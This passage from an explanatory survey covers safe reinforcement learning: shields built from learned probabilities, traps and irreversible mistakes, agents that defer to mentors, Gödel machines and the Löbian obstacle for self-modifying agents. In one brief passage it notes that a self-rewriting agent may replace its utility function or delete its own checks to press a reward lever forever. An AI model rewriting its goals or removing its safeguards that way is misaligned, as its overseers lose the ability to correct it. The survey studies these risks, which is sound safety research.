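The new shield is slower and uses more memory. On the small drone map, it checked about 700 choices per second, compared with 2,700 for the strict shield, and used about 430 megabytes of additional memory instead of 2. That speed is enough for many robots. But like Alshiekh and colleagues' proof, the guarantee requires a correct model, which must now also include the probabilities.

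### Learning the probabilities

Brorholt and colleagues studied agents that know which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. Their agent counts the outcomes as it learns and uses the counts to estimate a range for each probability. Every 1,000 runs, a model checker computes a new shield from these ranges. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks it because the true risk might be 30%. As more data narrow the range, the shield may begin to allow the action.

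A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe, much as Blackbox's learned rules could block their own counterexamples. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield during exploration, which makes up 5% of steps. This means the shield no longer guarantees safety during training, but when they limited exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks.

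Near the gravity well, the agent with no shield earned 30.35 but crashed almost every time. A shield computed from the true probabilities reduced crashes to 4.5% and the reward to 19.86. With a shield computed from learned probabilities, the crash rate was similar, about 4%, but the agent earned only 8.27. Not knowing the probabilities therefore lowered the reward slightly more than the safety limit did. Updating the shield more often did not raise the reward. With an update every 250 runs, the agent never crashed but earned −2.32, and with one every 2,000 runs, it earned 12.92 and crashed in 8.2% of runs.

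Caution did not always make the agent safe, either. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, although the shield was meant to keep the risk at 5%. The agent had settled on a mediocre route early on and so had the most data about it. The shield therefore rated that route safer than unfamiliar ones and kept the agent on it.

Another option is to collect the data before the agent starts to learn. Brorholt and colleagues describe *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) as doing this, with a shield that allows for the remaining uncertainty. The shield protects the agent during learning, but the data collection needs its own protection.

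An agent can also start with a model known to be cautious enough and relax it as it learns more, as in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025). For example, if measurements showed that the tank's inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, the shield could allow the agent to open the valve at up to 94.5 litres instead of 93. New information must never cause the shield to reclassify a safe state as unsafe, because the agent may already be in that state.

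*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) guards against this kind of mistake by splitting the data. The method uses one part to propose a larger safe set, and the shield adopts that set only if it passes a test on the other part. This resembles COMPOSER's gate, except that the test applies to the limits on the agent instead of the agent's policy. The agent still needs an initial safe set.

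*ProSh* (2025) does not need to be given a model. It adds a risk allowance to the agent's state and learns a "backup critic", which estimates how much risk remains if the agent switches to its safest behaviour. The guarantee depends on how accurate these estimates are, so it is weakest early in training, when the agent has the least experience. The paper suggests using a larger safety margin during that period, but leaves this to future work.

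## Learning where some mistakes cannot be undone: traps and asking for help

Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons every day. One button gives it a reward of 1. The other destroys it, so it earns nothing from then on. The buttons look the same, and the agent can tell them apart only by pressing one. A shield could block the deadly button if someone knew which one it was, and the agent could copy past presses if it had records of them, but this agent has neither a shield nor records.

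Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar example to show that no learner can guarantee good results both in a world where the left button is deadly and in one where the right button is. Over 1,000 days, an agent earns 1,000 if it starts with the safe button and nothing if it starts with the deadly one. If it presses left with probability q on the first day, its expected loss is 1,000 × q in the world where left is deadly and 1,000 × (1 − q) in the other. These losses add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more. The first press reveals which button is deadly, but an agent that pressed the deadly one can no longer use the information.

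Prior knowledge reduces the expected loss. If the agent believes there is a 10% chance that the left button is the deadly one, it should press left, which gives an expected loss of 100, compared with 900 for pressing right. The smallest expected loss over T days is T × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that the left button is deadly. This expected loss is an average over one world where the agent loses nothing and another where it loses everything. It is proportional to T, so the agent in this example expects to lose 10% of what it could have earned, however long it could live.

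Pressing the deadly button leads to a trap, a situation from which the agent can never recover its former prospects. *On Planning while Learning* (Safra and Tennenholtz, 1994) describes how an agent can avoid traps by running a reversible test. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp above the safe button, and flipping the switch back turns the lamp off. The agent can flip the switch, look at the lamp, flip the switch back and then press the safe button in either world. Finding such a plan is PSPACE-hard in general, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking a plan that a person proposes is often much easier, provided there are not too many possible worlds or observable situations. If no reversible test exists, the agent must get the information elsewhere.

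### Regret and the assumption behind most guarantees

Learning theorists measure an agent's losses as regret, which is the total reward the best policy would earn from the same starting situation minus the total the agent earns. They usually try to prove that regret grows more slowly than time. For instance, if regret after T steps is √T, the agent loses 10 in its first 100 steps and 100 in its first 10,000, so its average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. In the two-button problem, regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two worlds, so the average loss there never falls.

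Most proofs that regret grows slowly avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that the agent can get from every situation to every other, so after a mistake it loses only the time it needs to get back. Others assume that the agent is returned to its starting point at regular intervals, as in a video game. Regret can also be defined to ignore the lasting effects of earlier mistakes. By that measure, an agent that has pressed the deadly button has no further regret, because nothing it could do now would earn more.

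Trying everything is a reasonable way to learn if every mistake is recoverable, but it can be fatal if some are not. If an agent has two buttons, one of them deadly, and chooses at random in 5% of steps, it has a 2.5% chance per step of pressing the deadly one, even if it already believes that the other is better. Within 100 steps, it has a 92% chance of destroying itself. Kosoy points out that algorithms with slow-growing regret in the forgiving sense eventually enter every trap they encounter if they work in a wide enough range of environments.

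Researchers disagree about how unrealistic the assumption is. Kosoy, discussing Michael Cohen's essay *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, suggested a weaker version, in which a trusted baseline policy always stays close enough to the best path for the agent to get back within a fixed time. One objection was that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most superficially reasonable actions have no very important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately. This seems plausible for a robot choosing between corridors, but much less so for one performing surgery. Even if each action has only a very small chance of causing an irreversible mistake, such a mistake becomes likely over enough actions.

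### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even a much weaker standard than slow-growing regret is dangerous. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from its current situation. Formally, the gap V\*(h) − V(h) must approach 0 with probability 1, where V\*(h) is the highest expected future reward available after history h, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V(h) is the expected future reward under the agent's own policy. In the weak version, only the average gap over time must approach 0.

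An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. It may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it need never return to an earlier state. The standard is difficult to meet because the agent must succeed in every such environment. It otherwise seems undemanding, since past mistakes do not count against the agent and even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it.

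Suppose an agent often passes a red button. It presses the button n times and then never again. There is a computable environment that behaves like the real one until the next press and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments equally well. If the real environment gives the agent a value of 0.8, then in the other environment it would always get 0.2 less than it could by ignoring the button. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in both environments must therefore press again. The same argument applies after any number of presses, and to any computable course of action of fixed length, as long as the situation in which it could begin keeps recurring.

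Some courses of action may destroy the agent. If one of them has at least a 1% chance of doing so each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. With unlimited attempts, the chance of survival falls to zero, so the agent can avoid destruction only if such opportunities stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that, with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has access to its own destruction. Under their theorem, any other event likewise either happens or becomes inaccessible.

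The proof assumes "No Heaven", which means that no course of action in the real environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum. If the agent already received nearly the maximum reward forever, the imagined environment would offer nothing better and the agent could stop exploring. The designers could arrange this, but it would amount to freezing the agent's policy, so the assumption is mild. The existing asymptotically optimal agents also try everything even where the assumption is false.

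The word "incapacitated" is easier to dispute. Cohen and colleagues reason that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost a great deal of ability if it can no longer find any way to destroy itself. They note that, as mental hospitals recognise, even a pen gives a patient this ability. They accept that the description does not fit a chess program, which never had the ability. It might not fit a robot in a well-designed laboratory either. The theorem also sets no time limit on the agent's destruction, which could come after a trillion steps.

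But nobody has to build an agent that meets this standard. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although he knew he might be missing a great opportunity for the rest of his life.

An agent that weighs possible gains against possible losses can make the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always earns 0.5. Another action earns nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 25% chance of working from the first step and a 50% chance of never working. Each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still earns nothing, the chance that the action will ever work falls below 1%. Another attempt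 is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops.

If the action starts to work at step 200, this agent never finds out. An agent that gives up asymptotic optimality accepts such losses, but it can still fall into traps. If it wrongly believes that the deadly button is safe, it will press the button even when it is not trying to explore.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or a program that people already trust. At each step, Mentee either chooses its own action or defers to the mentor, and it is more likely to defer the more it expects to learn from the mentor's choice. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers falls to zero. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

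Mentee's test environment was a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more than the mentor did. It also did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

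People could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions, as a shield does. This interferes less than choosing the agent's actions for it, if they can recognise the danger in time. But a human pilot might never carry out a complicated and fatal sequence of manoeuvres, yet fail to recognise it when an agent begins it. If the pilot chooses the actions, the agent can benefit from caution that the pilot could not put into words.

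Only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own, it chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward, and it can enter a trap if it has generalised badly from what it has seen.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is also cautious when it acts alone. The agent selects its world models, starting with those it considers most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

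Suppose the hospital robot can take a familiar ramp or a new lift:

| Possible world | Robot's belief | Value of the lift | Value of the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lift works well | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The lift is slow | 8% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The lift traps the robot for good | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

The lift's expected value is 0.85, so a robot that maximised expected reward would take it. With β at 85%, the pessimistic robot considers only the first world and also takes the lift. With β at 95%, it considers the first two worlds, where the lift's worst case is 0.5, so it takes the ramp. With β at 99%, it considers all three worlds, and the lift's worst case falls to 0.

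Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so it also has a mentor. Before each action, the agent draws a possible world and a possible mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The proofs assume that the real world and the mentor's real policy are among those the agent considers possible, and that the agent's real rewards stay above some positive minimum.

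Their main safety result is that, for each event in a large class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it for the first time. Suppose the event is a fire. For every world the agent thinks possible, it also thinks possible a twin that is identical until the first fire and gives no reward afterwards. Until there is a fire, no observation can distinguish the two, so the agent's relative belief in them stays the same. If β is high enough, the twin of the real world is always among the worlds the agent includes in its worst case. Any action that would start a fire therefore has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either chooses something else or asks the mentor.

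The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the agent's initial belief in the real world and c is its initial belief in the twin as a fraction of w. If both are one in a thousand, limiting the probability to 1% requires 1 − β to be 10⁻⁸, so the agent has to consider worlds that cover 99.999999% of its belief. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would increase the agent's belief in the real world and so reduce the pessimism it needs.

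This guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, and nobody has to describe the event or recognise it when it happens. But the mentor can still cause the event, so people need to trust the mentor not to do so. The agent is also as cautious about a beneficial event that has never happened before, such as a new cure, as it is about a disaster. The largest obstacle is that the agent can carry out these calculations only with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter's results about reward and asking also hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long the agent needs.

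### Delegating an action

Kosoy obtained such an estimate by assuming that the agent has a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how an advisor chooses actions. At each step, the agent can act directly or delegate to the advisor. It acts directly only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take the same action.

In the two-button problem, the agent's two hypotheses are that the left button is safe and the advisor presses left, or that the right button is safe and the advisor presses right. Neither button is acceptable under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates. If the advisor presses left, the agent rules out the second hypothesis and presses left itself from then on. A single request eliminates the expected loss of 500.

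In larger problems, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, delegating to the advisor whenever the next action might not be safe. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. This keeps it from asking forever about remote possibilities but creates a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action in each state.

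If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its regret is at most of the order of H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of the order of H^(1/4). Leaving out constants, H = 10,000 gives a regret of at most 1,000 with 10 delegations, and H = 100 million gives a regret of at most 1 million with 100 delegations. The limit on average loss per step therefore falls from 10% to 1%, while the total number of delegations rises only tenfold.

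However, both bounds grow with roughly the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses multiply them by about 1,000. The bound on the average loss would then fall below 10% only for horizons of more than 10¹⁶ steps, even if every other factor were 1. The agent may do much better in practice, since the bound covers the worst case. The proof also requires a finite number of states and actions.

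### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A robot in the real world rarely sees the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore studies an agent that can meet infinitely many different situations. The agent's reward in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and its goal is to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks add up over many rounds, so a low average risk is not enough. Regret is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe for the mentor it can ask for help, minus the agent's own chance, and this difference must approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

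Plaut and colleagues first proved that access to a mentor is not enough in general to keep an agent safe. If the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds. The range from 0 to 1 has 20,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, but knowing which one it is gives no information about any other section. The wrong action carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 40,000 in the middle.

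The agent asks about at most 5% of the sections, so it can only guess in the others. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of only 1 in 80,000, but the agent makes about 475,000 of them, which leaves it about a 0.3% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Plaut and colleagues rule out such cases with two assumptions. The first is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the risk by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number. The example satisfies this assumption, so they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn.

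One measure of how simple a class of policies is is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. The class of rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because for any two different distances, no such rule brakes at the longer one but not at the shorter one.

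A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated. If an opponent can choose each situation exactly, it can keep picking a distance at which the agent's experience does not determine the right action, and force mistakes indefinitely. For that case, Plaut and colleagues require a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner.

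Their agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and also whenever its current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action that the agent now proposes. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. If n numbers describe a situation, regret over T rounds shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out logarithms and other factors. Both the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks therefore approach zero as T grows.

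### When an action changes everything that follows

The 2024 agent only has to avoid catastrophe and earns nothing for useful work. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions have permanent effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They measure regret as the difference between the agent's total reward and that of a mentor who starts in the same state but then acts independently. If the mentor's first action leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the agent's leads to 0 forever, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1.

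Plaut and colleagues split this regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent actually reaches. They showed that over T steps, the sum is at most T + 1 times the additive regret in the catastrophe problem, which adds up the extra risk from each step. For example, if the total risk of going astray over a million steps is 1%, the agent loses at most about 1% of the available reward. An algorithm with a guarantee against catastrophe in general therefore also earns nearly as much as the mentor, without any change.

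In the new result, both regret and the number of questions are on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows what the two papers' formulas give for a million steps. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so it is more useful for comparing rows than for predicting results.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | 2024: extra risk of catastrophe | 2024: steps with a question | 2025: steps with a question, and average loss |
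|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 28% | 53% | 32% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 53% |

The number of questions rises so quickly because the agent needs examples from every part of the space of situations. If each situation is described by ten numbers, the 2025 formula implies that the share of steps with a question falls to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, although a good description of the scene might need far fewer. Starting the agent with recorded examples could also reduce questions considerably.

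The agent must also measure exactly how far its situation is from earlier ones. The measure has to reflect what matters for safety, which may not match how similar the situations look. For example, if the cancer risk of a spot on an X-ray jumped at 3 millimetres, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would have to count as far apart. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

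### How far an agent can surpass its mentor

Plaut and colleagues' agents learn only from the mentor's answers and never observe rewards. They cannot tell whether another action would be better than the mentor's, so they are guaranteed only to perform nearly as well as the mentor. That is enough for a surgical robot whose mentor is an excellent surgeon, but not if people hope the robot will outperform the surgeon.

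Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does observe rewards, so it can improve on a careless mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads in more than half of all steps, and so earns more than the mentor's average of 0.75. But as β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided that a program can identify such actions within certain limits on time and memory.

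Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible result, because its regret is measured against the optimal policy rather than the advisor's. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, and the advisor makes each one correctly half the time without ever entering a trap. The advisor completes the task about once in a million attempts. The agent sees each correct choice often enough to know it is safe, and can then make all 20 every time. The advisor therefore has to know what is safe but doesn't have to be good at the task.

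However, Kosoy's agent can reach the optimum only if the advisor sometimes takes each action that the optimum requires. If a hospital porter never uses one of the lifts, the robot has no evidence that the lift is safe, even if using it would halve every journey. Mentee might try the lift anyway if the expected reward were high enough, but it has no safety guarantee for such actions. The theory so far therefore allows an agent to combine a mentor's safe actions better than the mentor can, but not to safely discover an action that the mentor never takes.

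Mentors also take time and money, and some tasks have no mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of not acting. The agent learns only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic, and abstains in situations too unlike those it knows. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's expected regret grows more slowly than time, though the bound also depends on how often very unfamiliar situations occur. This approach works only where doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for a delivery robot but not for a self-driving car in the middle of a motorway.

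### Safe only in the limit

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen argues that even an agent that learns human values correctly from evidence cannot be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Such an agent can presumably learn almost any set of values if it observes the right evidence, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and there is a tiny probability that they flip exactly the bits needed to create this sequence.

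The argument does not rule out safety in the limit. Over enough time, the share of bits that cosmic rays flip settles at its very low average, and a competent learner can allow for errors at that rate. Cohen used the argument to ask whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit, and did not consider the cosmic rays themselves a serious danger.

They can, if they accept a probability slightly below 1. If a disaster required 1,000 particular bits to flip, each independently with a chance of one in a billion, its probability would be 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰, which is above zero but too small for any designer to worry about. One reply to the essay suggested proving that, by a given time, the agent is within a stated distance of the best result with a stated probability. Another pointed out that an agent that has seen a lot of evidence would probably need much more false evidence to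 change its beliefs.

Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is safe "not just asymptotically", because its bounds hold for a given horizon and not only at infinity. The bounds assume that the advisor never enters a trap and that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. These assumptions exclude Cohen's example. Kosoy also described a version that tolerates a small probability that the advisor's policy leads to lasting harm or corrupts the information the agent receives.

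A guarantee with a stated probability can also be more useful than one that holds with certainty in the limit. An agent that causes a disaster on its first day and behaves perfectly ever after is safe in the limit. Cohen and Hutter showed that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing a disaster that has never happened before, even on its first day, provided that the mentor does not cause it.

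## Agents that change their own program: Gödel machines and their limits

All the learning agents described so far keep part of their program fixed. PRODIGY could learn new control rules but not a new way of learning them, and Kosoy's agent never revises its method for deciding when to delegate. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that learns and the part that decides which rewrites to accept. Unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine, a Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change raises its expected utility, usually the total reward it expects over the rest of its life.

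### A proof before every change

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learner, such as a Q-learning agent. The other searches for proofs from axioms, or statements it takes as given. The axioms describe the machine's own code, how the computer carries out instructions, what the designers know about the environment, and which events bring reward. A program can contain a full description of itself, just as some programs can print their own source code.

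The proof searcher produces possible rewrites together with proofs about them. It is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

utility of switching to the new code now > utility of carrying on with the present code

Once it has such a proof, the machine hands control to the new code, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers everything the present code might do later, including finding a better rewrite. Suppose the hospital robot has 100 working days left and earns one point for every minute it saves. Rewrite A saves 10 minutes a day from today. If the robot keeps searching, in 20 days it will find rewrite B, which saves 15 minutes a day. If A deletes the proof searcher, the robot can never switch to B. Adopting A is then worth 100 × 10 = 1,000 points and waiting for B is worth 80 × 15 = 1,200, so the robot should wait.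 If A keeps the searcher, the robot can adopt A now and B later, which is worth 20 × 10 + 80 × 15 = 1,400 points.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for a later one. The proof is that if waiting were better, the machine could not have proved the opposite. A proof of the target theorem also accounts for all the later changes the rewrite leads to, so the machine does not need a second program to check changes to its checker, or a third to check the second.

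This argument requires the robot's axioms to be true, or at least true enough for the comparison to be correct, because consistent axioms can still be false. If they describe a lift that the hospital has since removed, the robot can reason correctly from them and still overvalue a rewrite that sends it to an empty shaft.

The theorem gives a form of performance safety, but only for expected utility. The machine can accept a rewrite that makes the laboratory unreachable if the time saved elsewhere adds more utility than the rewrite loses. Designers can choose a utility function that measures the worst case instead of the average. They can also build limits on behaviour into the rewards, but only the rewards make the machine keep to those limits. The machine may replace its utility function if it can prove that doing so gives higher expected utility under the old one. If pressing a lever forever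 earns the most reward, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Proofs that are too long or do not exist

Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many proof-writing programs in turn and gives shorter ones more time. If the programs are built from a set of 16 instructions, a program with n instructions gets roughly 1/16ⁿ of the total time. If the right program has 10 instructions and needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10¹⁵ steps, or 13 days at a billion steps per second. If the right program has 20 instructions and also needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 38 billion years.

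The searcher is still "optimal" in the usual computer science sense, because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the proof. The machine may also speed up its searcher, but it must first use the slow version to prove that the speedup is worthwhile. Small rewrites may be easier to justify. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge and the shops close in half an hour. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove quickly that it should leave now.

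Some useful changes cannot be proved to be improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If the statement that a change is an improvement is one of these, a Gödel machine must ignore the change, even with unlimited time to search for a proof. Schmidhuber acknowledged that in some specially constructed environments the machine can never prove any target theorem, so it never changes its original program.

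A Gödel machine must ignore a useful change to its program if it cannot prove that the change is useful. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, because he thought people could not do much without a proof either. But people often adopt useful changes without a proof, after trying them out. The machine's proofs also depend on axioms that describe its environment, and nobody has good enough axioms for most software.

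*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes improving on some measure of utility from becoming able to solve a new kind of problem. If a computer can simulate a Gödel machine's proof search and everything the machine has access to, no rewrite lets the machine decide a question that was undecidable with those resources. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Schmidhuber's theorem to language models that improve themselves. The model needs an external axiom system and utility function that it can read but not change, and the guarantee covers only changes with a certified proof.

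### The Löbian obstacle

Another gap arises when the successor will also act on proofs. A machine that rewrites itself thoroughly cannot predict everything its successor will do; if it could, it would hardly need the successor. It therefore has to approve the successor on general grounds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013 by studying "tiling" agents, which MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) describes as agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most obvious design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a difficulty now called the Löbian obstacle.

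Suppose the hospital robot takes an action only if it has proved, in a proof system T, that the action is safe. It wants to install a new version of itself that follows the same rule and also uses T. It might reason as follows:

1. The new version will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action the new version takes will be safe.

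The robot can establish step 1 by reading the new version's code. For step 2, T itself would have to prove the claim for every action, because the robot accepts only what it can prove in T. This applies even though step 2 seems harmless, given that the robot already relies on T for its own actions.

Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves X, then X", T also proves X. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can prove its own reliability about a statement only when it can already settle that statement. If T proved step 2 for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including driving down the stairs, and the robot's rule would permit them all. If T could also prove that driving down the stairs is dangerous, T would be inconsistent.

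The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let X be "driving down the stairs is safe", and suppose that T proves "if T proves X, then X". Logicians can construct a sentence S with this meaning:

S: if T proves S, then X.

T can now reason in four steps:

1. Suppose T proves S. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves S.
2. According to S, X follows from this, so T proves X.
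3. By the assumption about T, X is then true. So if T proves S, then X.
4. This conclusion is S itself, so T has proved S. T can verify that it has done so, and X follows.

None of these steps uses any fact about stairs, so the same reasoning would prove any other statement that T trusted itself about.

The theorem shows that T cannot prove, in general, that every statement it proves is true. All of those statements may still be true, and people may have good reason to believe that they are.

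Some rewrites avoid the obstacle. If a new route calculation always gives the same routes as the old one, only faster, the robot can prove this by comparing the two calculations. A faster proof searcher is a harder case, because the extra speed helps only if the rewrites it leads to are good, and the machine's reason to expect this is that it will have proved them good. Schmidhuber, however, expected it to be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worthwhile.

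*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a Gödel machine proves statements about expected utility, not about whether its successor's proof system is consistent. The machine may therefore be able to justify some rewrites without proving consistency, but the utility of a successor that acts on proofs still depends on whether those proofs lead to good actions. Schmidhuber's theorem that a rewrite with a proof is a good one holds either way, but Löb's theorem limits how many rewrites can have such a proof.

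### Limited trust between versions

A proof system can prove that everything a weaker system proves is true. Let T₁ be a system T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A robot that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five rewrites, the robot uses T₀ and can approve no further successors in this way. Starting with T₁₀₀ allows more rewrites, but each version can still prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites are supposed to improve the program.

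Benya Fallenstein's technique of parametric polymorphism avoids this countdown. Each agent must prove that its plan is safe for κ steps, where κ is an unspecified finite number. If its successor proves that a plan is safe for κ steps, the original agent can conclude only that the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps. But the original agent also takes one step itself, which brings the total to the required κ. The successor also uses κ rather than a smaller number, so it can approve its own successor by the same reasoning.

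According to *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, every agent in such a chain can build another like itself, and none will discover that κ has run out, although some readers thought a late one would. But because κ is always finite, the agent has no proof that covers the whole future. The technique was first applied to agents that accept any plan they can prove good enough, and then to agents that improve on a fallback plan. It does not yet work for an agent that insists on the best possible plan.

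*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* includes a much simpler rule. In its toy example, a good agent always says yes to chocolate. Agent X accepts a successor Y only if X can prove that Y always says yes and that Y accepts no successor that X would reject. X can accept an exact copy of itself because the copy accepts the same successors. If Y later accepts Z, X would have accepted Z too, so X's standard applies to every later successor and X never has to rely on Y's proofs.

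This resembles Gordon's result that an agent can always delete transitions from its plan, and it has a similar drawback. The set of acceptable successors can shrink from one version to the next but never grow. An agent that started with weak axioms could never switch to stronger ones to approve improvements it cannot yet prove good.

It does not help to let the agent act if it proves that an action is safe or if it proves that the action is provably safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows that the agent might prove that at least one of these is true without proving which. The action would be safe either way, but neither rule would permit it. Adding more rules cannot close this gap in general, because Löb's theorem also applies to the expanded system.

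One can also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like S. It offers two replacements that let an agent reason about itself without contradiction, but they do so by weakening some of what the standard models assume an agent knows and believes about itself.

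### Trust in probabilities

An agent that does not require certainty can trust its future reasoning much more. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes logical inductors, programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute for longer. A logical inductor expects its beliefs to change only for good reasons. Even if it considers a statement unlikely today, when it assumes that it will later consider the statement more than 95% likely, it now gives it a probability of at least about 95%.

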